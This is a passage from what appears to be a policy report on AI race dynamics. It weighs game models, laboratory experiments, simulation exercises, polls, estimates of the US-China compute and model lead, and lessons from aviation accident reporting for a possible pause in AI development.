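All of these models assume that the two sides agree about the risk, but real rivals do not. With the invented payoffs used earlier, one country might believe the probabilities of catastrophe are 0.1 and 0.2 while the other believes they are 0.3 and 0.4. The optimist races whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist would prefer a joint pause, but it knows the optimist will race, so it races too, because it expects a payoff of −4 from racing and −16 from pausing alone. One optimistic country is enough to start a race that the other thinks has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. In this case, evidence that changed the optimist's mind about the risk would do more to prevent a race than a treaty offer would.

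A country is also not a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, so short-term decisions can go against the country's long-term interest. A company's investors can lose no more than they put in, so a catastrophe looks less harmful to them than it is. Most of these models also treat a joint pause as free of risk, but a real one might only postpone the same risk.

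A model can show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises. For example, rivalry, distrust and a large prize do not prove that each side must race, because all three are also present in the assurance game. A model can also show which facts would change the answer, such as how much a second racer adds to the danger, but it cannot supply those facts. The disaster probability of 0.8 in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is not a forecast, because nobody knows how to measure enmity or safety on a scale from 0 to 1. A model also cannot predict which of the two stable outcomes of an assurance game will occur, because that depends on what the players expect of each other.

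## Laboratory games, simulation exercises and surveys

Experimenters can observe how people play assurance games and prisoner's dilemmas for money. Most experiments so far are about climate change, where everyone gains if enough people emit less, but each person would prefer that others do it.

### Avoiding a shared disaster

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues had 30 groups of six students play a game for ten rounds. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 per round into a common account. If the group paid in €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they all lost everything with a probability they knew from the start.

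When groups that missed the target had a 90% chance of losing their remaining money, five out of ten reached it. At 50% one group did, and at 10% none did. A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded, whereas members of a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 each at the 90% risk. Half the groups facing that risk failed, although everyone knew the target, the cost and the penalty.

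*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared groups of players that knew the threshold for disaster with groups that did not. Those that knew it nearly always stayed on the safe side, even if they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold was.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. They had 500 students play five versions of a game in groups of ten, with ten groups per version. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. In one version the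 threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, a computer drew it at random from a range around 150 after everyone had bought their chips.

| Threshold (chips) | Results for ten groups | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145–155 | Four removed the risk entirely and six reduced it | 80% |
| 140–160 | None avoided disaster | 55% |
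| 135–165 | None avoided disaster | 46% |
| 100–200 | One reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

The sudden drop between the second and third rows follows from the price of the last few chips. An expensive chip costs the buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points. That is worth €1.50 to the buyer, so a player gains by buying the chip if the others have all done their part. Over a range of 20 chips, it is worth only €0.75, so the same player gains by keeping the money, although the chip is still worth about €8 to the group. The incentive changes at a range of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Below that range the students were in an assurance game, and above it they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

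Better information can restore cooperation if it is precise enough. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in groups of six play a version of Milinski's game with $40 each. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed to $84–156 or to $108–132.

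With a threshold of $120, nine out of ten fully informed groups would have avoided disaster, compared with three of the groups that got no warning, four that got the vague warning and seven that got the precise one. With so few groups, the difference between seven and three could be due to chance, but players clearly paid more after a precise warning than without one. Even so, only two of the groups with the precise warning paid the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe.

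### An unknown threshold for AI

Nobody knows what level of AI capability is dangerous, or whether there is a single such level. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models pacing with a safety threshold that advances at a fixed rate, but real developers have no known threshold, or even an agreed range for one. Cooperation tends to be especially poor when players don't know the odds. Each developer can reason that its next model will probably not cause a catastrophe, so a shared fear of one may not be enough to sustain a pause.

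By the same arithmetic, cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. The dividing line is the ratio of the loss to the net cost of restraint, and €15 is fairly small compared with the price of the chips. If the students had stood to lose €95 each, cooperation would have been stable in theory even with the widest range, 100–200. For someone who thinks that a superintelligence would kill everyone, the loss is so large that almost any uncertainty would be tolerable. An unknown threshold harms cooperation most when the players expect a serious setback but not extinction. No laboratory can test this with stakes of that size, and the rivals would all have to believe in the danger.

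The climate games also probably tempted players less than a pause would tempt AI companies. A student who paid nothing saved a few euros, but a company that keeps developing AI while others pause may gain customers and investors.

Negotiators can create a threshold where none exists naturally, for example by limiting the compute in a single training run. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Milinski in which an intermediate target halfway through the game made groups somewhat more likely to reach the final one. This suggests that a pause agreement might do better with several checkable steps. But crossing an agreed limit doesn't by itself cause a disaster, so the parties must also penalize crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

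### Games with a race to win

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do when there is a prize for finishing first. They recruited players online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

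A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

In the version with a 90% maximum risk, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, and two who always choose Unsafe about 7. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe can expect about 12. For players who never change course, this is an assurance game. Yet players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in this version, the same as in the 60% version, and 64% of the time in the 10% version. The average for all 338 players was 58%.

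The rival's previous choice affected players' decisions more than the size of the risk did. In one of the main analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. There is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind affected players' choices. This effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after the data did not support their original hypotheses, so researchers should repeat the experiment before policymakers rely on either finding.

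If people copy their rivals, that helps the case for Irving's conditional pause, because they may copy caution as well as recklessness. But unlike in the AI race, a setback in the game hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so the players never had to decide whether to risk other people's safety.

Researchers have also had language models play such games, and the results depend heavily on the model. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) covers seven models in races with two to five players. Some models that recalled the rules well still lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs, and the models differed widely in how they responded to opponents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies play similarly when they compete but differently when they can cooperate. The choice of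 model could therefore make a simulated race more or less cooperative, so these simulations are a poor substitute for experiments with human players.

### Intelligence Rising

Simulation exercises give players more realistic roles and far more freedom than laboratory games do. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed from 2017 onwards, teams play the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, and can keep these decisions secret. The goal is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

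*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players. Groups from AI companies played four of the games, groups from think tanks and charities played seven, and groups from university courses played seven. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

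Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who give no exact count. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. In quite a few games, the side losing the race launched an attack to stop the leader, which is the danger that Katzke and Futerman deduce from the assumptions behind a race.

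The most troubling result is that no team ever delayed deploying its transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This counts against the claim that a careful developer will slow down when the danger is close. Many players knew the arguments about AI risk well and, while playing companies, had spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was.

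The rules probably encouraged this. The game has victory conditions and a last turn, so a team that waited could run out of time to win. A roll of the dice decided whether the AI was safe, and the players faced no real consequences if it wasn't. Real developers don't know when the race will end, although they may come to think they do, and Abraham and colleagues' model suggests that restraint is most fragile near the finish.

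The designers also built part of the outcome into the game by having companies race ahead unless governments act early. The study consists of the recollections of three facilitators who had helped to design the game, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how an agreement might fail than of how often one would. The facilitators concluded that good outcomes almost always required coordination, with years of building trust and a rigorous way to check compliance.

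### What the public wants

Most Americans say AI is advancing too quickly. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of US adults held this view, while 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% weren't sure. In an early May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said "too fast". In another YouGov poll a few weeks later, majorities of Democrats (71%), independents (59%) and Republicans (66%) said AI was advancing too quickly.

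Small changes in wording change what a poll measures. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll on the use of AI rather than its development. Six in ten voters thought its use was moving too quickly, and three in ten thought the pace was right. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people surprised by the pace may still welcome it.

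In another Fox News poll, which addressed the race argument more directly, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Mentioning China evidently didn't persuade most voters to put speed first. But "careful" is an attractive word, and voters could have chosen it while assuming that the United States would keep its lead. None of these polls tested whether people would still want a pause if China refused to join.

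Mentioning a drawback in that question might change the answers a good deal. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. People who say that AI is moving too fast might be just as sensitive to the drawbacks of slowing it down, such as a weaker economy or a Chinese lead.

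### From players to companies and governments

Differences between versions of a laboratory game are probably better evidence about companies and governments than the success rates are. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only how much the students knew about the threshold, and there is no obvious reason why a board of directors would find a vague danger easier to act on than a student does. The 58% in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment can't be used to estimate how often AI companies will cut corners, because a board doesn't decide like someone playing online for £2.

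Companies and governments have ways to cooperate that the students lacked, such as binding contracts, inspections and years of negotiation. But they disagree about how large the danger is, whereas everyone in a laboratory reads the same instructions. Voters don't make these decisions directly, but the polls suggest that most Americans would initially support their government if it wanted to slow AI down.

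## Measurements of the lead and of what a pause would cost

What the United States would lose by pausing alone depends on how far ahead of China it is, and that lead varies by measure. Its released models are somewhere between two and ten months ahead in ability, and it has roughly six to ten times as much compute.

### The lead in months

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. The leading American models are mostly closed. How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is therefore a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

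Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight model on an index that allows comparison over time. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so access to American chips doesn't guarantee a small gap.

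The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

Harder tests show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Questions from public tests can end up in training data, and developers can choose which results to publish. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model looked roughly level with the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, committed to a list of tests in advance and found that V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek had left out. CAISI estimated an overall lag of about eight months, according to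 dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The gap also differs by field. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% for hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. CAISI cautioned that its estimate for Kimi K3 came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that month that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's October model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks.

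All these figures compare released models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If American companies hold back more than Chinese companies do, the true lead is longer than the published one.

### The lead in compute

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimated its capacity for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). They worked out how much power the site could use from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. The chips in operation are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard American AI chip, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest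 AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

One site can't represent a whole country, but national estimates also show the United States ahead in compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%, a ratio of just over six to one. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts the ratio at about seven to one and the US lead in models at six to nine months. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses a ratio of nine to one.

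The ratio depends partly on whether one counts the chips inside a country or those its companies use. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarises figures from the South China Morning Post, remote access to foreign cloud services gives China the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026. That is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger.

China is in a much better position on electricity than on chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a US lead of only 2.3 to one. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how expanding its power supply could help China narrow the gap. The extra electricity helps most if China can also get the chips.

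American export controls are a large part of the reason China can't match American computing power. Since 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and it also limits Chinese manufacturers' access to what they need to make their own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and it gets less compute from each gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory and will get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, and so matched Nvidia's memory supply, it would still produce only about a ninth as much compute. Epoch AI also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented,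 a weakness that export controls did not create.

### Why the two measures diverge

A ninth of the compute can be enough to stay within a few months of the leader because American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. They use the rest for experiments and serving customers. A Chinese company can put a larger share of its smaller stock of compute into a few important training runs. Followers also learn from the leader's products and published work, and they don't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments.

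In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), Lennart Heim, a compute researcher at RAND, argued that China would probably match American models that year while the United States kept its advantage in total compute. The first prediction was too bold, since CAISI still found a lag of eight months in April 2026. But his distinction between matching models and matching total compute has held up. The lag shows how soon a rival can have a model as good as today's best one, whereas total compute largely determines how many copies the rival can run and how many experiments it can try at once.

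### Whether the United States can afford pacing

Parrack argues that the United States has a large enough compute advantage to develop AI at less than full speed. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. By his estimate, this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The square root of the compute ratio is almost the same number (√3.5 ≈ 1.87).

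The same rule shows what happens if the American company moves part of its compute to safety and security. The lead here is measured in months of the Chinese company's progress, assuming no company copies another.

| American research compute, relative to the Chinese company's | Share of American compute freed | Relative research speed | Change in lead over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0% | 1.87 | +10 months |
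| 2 | 43% | 1.41 | +5 months |
| 1 | 71% | 1 | None |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.71 | −3.5 months |

Parrack suggests that the United States could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute. It could also devote twice as much compute to research as China does, which would still increase its lead, and use the rest to make AI safer and harder to steal.

But the top row does not fit the record. If American companies had been working almost twice as fast, their lead should have grown by most of a year in 2026, but Epoch AI's average is still four months, and the lag in hacking has shrunk. Perhaps AI systems have only recently become useful enough as researchers for extra compute to make such a difference, or perhaps Chinese companies keep up by copying. If they do keep up by copying, the table exaggerates how much the United States gains by going fast. It also exaggerates how much the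 United States would lose by slowing down, because the Chinese companies would slow down too.

A company could also take compute for safety research from its customers instead of from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among all three. Moving compute from customers to safety early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. In Gan's baseline case, also cutting capability research improves these results by no more than one percentage point. Taking compute only from customers would leave the company's lead intact, but the numbers depend on how much the extra compute improves safety, which nobody has measured well. Few people who want a pause would accept a remaining risk of 51%.

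Parrack adds that going slower might not cause any overall delay. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. That is possible, but the evidence comes mostly from one company, and better containment might have prevented the same accidents without slowing research.

He also considers three serious objections. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. With a nine-to-one American lead in compute, a company with a ninth of the American total would still have as much as all of China. If five American companies held equal shares, each would have 1.8 times China's total and, by the square-root rule, would do research about 1.3 times as fast as the pooled project. Pooling would therefore remove much of the American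 advantage in speed, but not all of it.

Export controls might fail during a US slowdown, which is a more serious problem because the ratio of American to Chinese compute depends on policy. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that in 2026 the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China if there were no chip exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much if it allowed sales of Nvidia's B30A chip. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

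Chips also reach China despite export controls. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used procurement and trade records to trace three likely routes, including direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. In November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access that may slow the growth of rented compute. Controls could fail even without a pause, but a country that had slowed down would have less room for error.

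Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident. A government that believed it was eight months ahead, when it was three, could plan a six-month pause and end up behind. Keeping research compute at twice China's level would leave a margin, but only if American officials knew China's level. Even the careful estimate for Horinger has an upper bound almost four times its lower bound.

### What remains of a lead after a pause

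If a country is *L* months ahead and pauses for *k* months while its rival continues at the same speed, *L* − *k* months of the lead remain. Suppose instead that a share *c* of the rival's progress depended on new models from the leader. The rival slows down by that share during the pause, and *L* − (1 − *c*)*k* remains. If the rival steals the leader's best model and can run it, nothing remains, however long the lead was. Here is what a three-month pause would leave:

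| Lead before the pause | No copying | A third of the rival's progress depends on copying | Rival steals the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 1 month | 0 |
| 4 months | 1 month | 2 months | 0 |
| 8 months | 5 months | 6 months | 0 |

These are national leads. An American company's nearest rival is usually another American company, so the country's lead over China may hardly change if one company pauses alone.

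The third column describes distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The effect would be delayed, because those companies could keep learning from existing models until they caught up with them. Anthropic, by contrast, wants the government to disrupt distillation, which would protect the American lead whether or not anyone paused.

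Theft matters more. In July the security startup Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a government's hackers could easily do worse. A rival that stole an AI system able to do research by itself would erase the American lead just when the United States wanted to use it for safety work. Harjas concludes that American companies should not build more advanced AI until they can keep such hackers out. Parrack also thinks slower development would give companies time to improve their security, probably with government help.

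A pause can therefore leave a longer expected lead than racing does. Suppose a country is eight months ahead and has a 50% chance of losing its entire lead to theft. Its expected lead is four months. If a two-month pause for security work reduces the chance of theft to 25%, the expected lead is 0.75 × 6, or 4.5 months. With these invented numbers, a pause that achieves the same reduction increases the expected lead if it lasts less than about 2.7 months. This assumes that the security work requires a pause, but a company might be able to hire more security staff and continue training.

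### Faster progress and the build-up of compute

A month's lead matters more if progress speeds up. If AI began to improve four times as fast, for example, a three-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old pace.

Such a speed-up could come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that make the next round faster. The columnist Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, uses this possibility to argue against slowing down. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, as saying that a country that falls behind in such a technology may never catch up, whereas during the Cold War the United States could always have built more missiles.

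If better AI made its owner's progress permanently faster, going from slightly ahead to slightly behind would be disastrous. A pause shorter than the lead would do much less harm, because the leader would still be ahead when it resumed and would still benefit from its better system. Thiessen's argument therefore applies mainly to long pauses and to leads that nobody can measure. It also leaves out copying, which has so far kept Chinese developers within months of the frontier.

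Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by a year. That delay is relative to the United States at full speed, not relative to China, so a lead of only a few months could survive it. In their example, a company normally spends 64% of its compute on capability research. If a Chinese company did the same and faced no limit, the American company's research compute would fall from 3.5 times the Chinese company's to 0.82 times. By the square-root rule, the American company would then work at about 0.91 times the Chinese company's speed and lose about a month of its lead in a year.

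Larsen and Dean's proposal also illustrates a common objection to pausing, which is that a pause might end in the kind of leap its supporters most wanted to avoid. Companies keep buying chips during a pause, so when it ends they can suddenly train a much larger model than the last one, without having learned from the models in between. If the 15% limit ended overnight after a year, research compute would jump by a factor of 64/15, or about 4.3, and research would go roughly twice as fast.

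Pausing could still save time even if the objection is right, because the chips would have arrived anyway and companies would otherwise have been using them for research all along. But the objection does show that the way a pause ends matters. Regulators could raise the limit in small steps and require tests at each one, or restrict purchases of new chips as well. A stock of idle or redirected chips is also useful in the rivalry with China, because it allows the United States to speed up again quickly if China races ahead. The same chips create the danger of a burst of progress after the pause, so a pause designed to remove that danger would also reduce the United States' ability to catch up.

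### What a lead can buy

Parrack thinks the number of AI systems each country can run matters more than a few months' difference in quality. With nine times the compute and models of similar quality, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers, including several to defend against each Chinese attacker. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China (8.5 units to 0.5). Almost none of this advantage depends on training the next model as fast as possible, because people could keep using existing models during a pause in training.

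It is harder to infer military power from these ratios. A hacker needs only one weakness that the defenders missed, and extra AI workers cannot replace the factories, alliances and logistics that Bauschard thinks Amodei neglects. A narrow lead could still matter a great deal in cyberwarfare, because the weapons are software and a new model can be put to use within days.

RAND argues that abundant compute lets American companies use AI widely, try more approaches and sell services abroad. Anthropic, which would profit from an American lead, expects that if the United States protects its compute advantage, democracies will set the rules for AI in 2028 and be most likely to engage China successfully on safety.

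Data centres full of American chips also run Chinese models, so American infrastructure helps Chinese developers win users (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Beijing's priorities and the shortage of chips have also led Chinese companies to compete in ways other than building the most capable model. A country could stay ahead at the frontier and still lose customers to cheaper models that are good enough.

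### How governments have misjudged their rivals

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project. German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, and in November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg that showed Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because he had joined it to deter Hitler, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. By then the government had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan and rivalry with the Soviet Union. A race can continue after its original justification has gone, so a developer that races because of China should be able to say what evidence about China would make it slow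 down.

The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 was based on overestimates of the Soviet missile force. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, using photographs from spy satellites, analysts reduced their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The actual number was 4. The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could build if it tried, but politicians treated it as a forecast of what it would build. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

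Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Estimates of China's AI capacity could also be wrong in either direction. Everlyn and colleagues found that published figures for China's data centres differed by a factor of 15.

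## Accident reporting in aviation

Airlines and aircraft manufacturers compete fiercely, yet they regularly tell each other how their aircraft crashed or nearly crashed. This matters to the race argument because AI developers can't judge when to slow down unless they hear about each other's accidents, and competition gives each of them a reason to keep quiet. Aviation's record of sharing this information goes back to the 1940s and includes cases in which companies or governments hid what they knew.

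### The Chicago Convention

Fifty-two states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in December 1944, which led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency. Article 26 of the convention covers crashes of foreign aircraft that kill or seriously injure someone or point to a serious technical defect. The country where the crash happens must hold an inquiry, let the aircraft's country of registration send observers, and give that country the findings.

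ICAO's detailed rules are in Annex 13, which it first adopted in April 1951. The current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), lists every amendment since then. The rules that encourage candour arrived slowly. In 1965, ICAO gave the country that built the aircraft rights in the investigation. In 1975, it set out the objective of an investigation, and in 2001 it called for voluntary, non-punitive reporting of incidents. The sole objective is now to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and each country must have an investigating authority independent of its aviation regulator. The rules also cover serious incidents, which differ from accidents "only in the result".

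A government would find it hard to hide the cause of a foreign crash to protect its own manufacturer. The country where the crash happened must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, as well as the operator's country. A country whose citizens died can send an expert to the site and receive the final report, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. But enforcement is weak. States may depart from most of Annex 13 if they notify ICAO, although the basic duties in Article 26 bind every state.

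### The Comet inquiry

The British de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, several years ahead of any American competitor. On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35 people. The state-owned airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to address every cause they could think of. It resumed flights on 23 March, although nobody knew why the aircraft had crashed. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate. BOAC had needed to keep its Comets grounded until its engineers found the cause of the first crash.

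Government engineers then put a Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* reports that the fuselage failed at the corner of a window after 3,060 pressure cycles. By the end of August, salvage crews had recovered 70% of the Elba aircraft, and its wreckage showed the same metal fatigue, in which repeated loads make cracks grow. A court of inquiry under Lord Cohen published these findings in February 1955 and found nobody negligent.

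As Aerossurance points out, engineers had known about fatigue for more than a century, but they did not know how to test a design for it properly. De Havilland had put a section of cabin through thousands of pressure cycles, but it had already overloaded the same section in a strength test, which happened to make the metal more resistant to fatigue. British rules therefore changed in 1956 to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests.

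Boeing and Douglas, the main American manufacturers, could read all this while developing their own jets. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later recalled their representatives admitting that the same thing would have happened to one of them if not for the Comet's troubles. A redesigned Comet began flying across the Atlantic on 4 October 1958, three weeks before the Boeing 707. But the 707 was larger and could fly further, and Boeing built more than 800, compared with 114 Comets of all versions.

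The crashes and the four years out of service would have done much of the damage to Britain's position in the jet market whatever the court had published, and the 707 was a better product for most airlines. Britain could not have hidden the crashes either. Still, its competitors learned from Britain's losses without having to bear them. The case supports part of the race argument, since Britain stopped and its rivals took the market. It also shows that a loss to the country that stops need not be a loss to the world, because passengers everywhere got safer jets.

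### TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 flew into Mount Weather in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, found that the pilots and the controller had misunderstood each other. The controller had cleared the flight for its approach 44 miles from the airport without giving a minimum altitude. The pilots thought this meant they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, while the controller expected them to follow their chart, which gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that area. The captain noticed the higher figure but decided it did not apply.

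Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the crew reported the incident through a programme the airline had started in January 1974, which let pilots report incidents anonymously and without punishment. The airline contacted the control tower at Dulles and asked several of its own pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend changes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. It sent its own crews a notice, which TWA's crews did not get, warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally put crews on their own.

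Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that United kept quiet to gain an advantage over TWA. Airlines had no system for passing such warnings to each other, and the pilots United consulted gave it reason to think the mistake was unusual. United had also promised its pilots not to volunteer information that would identify them to outsiders. That promise persuaded the crew to report, but it may also have made United more cautious about sharing what they said.

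The FAA had less excuse, because the US Air Force had questioned its procedures in 1967 and TWA itself had written to the FAA in July 1970 that the ambiguity could lead to disaster. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it the following June. TWA knew about the general danger, but did not know that a crew had just nearly hit a mountain because of it. TWA could have learned this through a channel between airlines, but someone would still have had to act on the warning.

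### NASA as a neutral host

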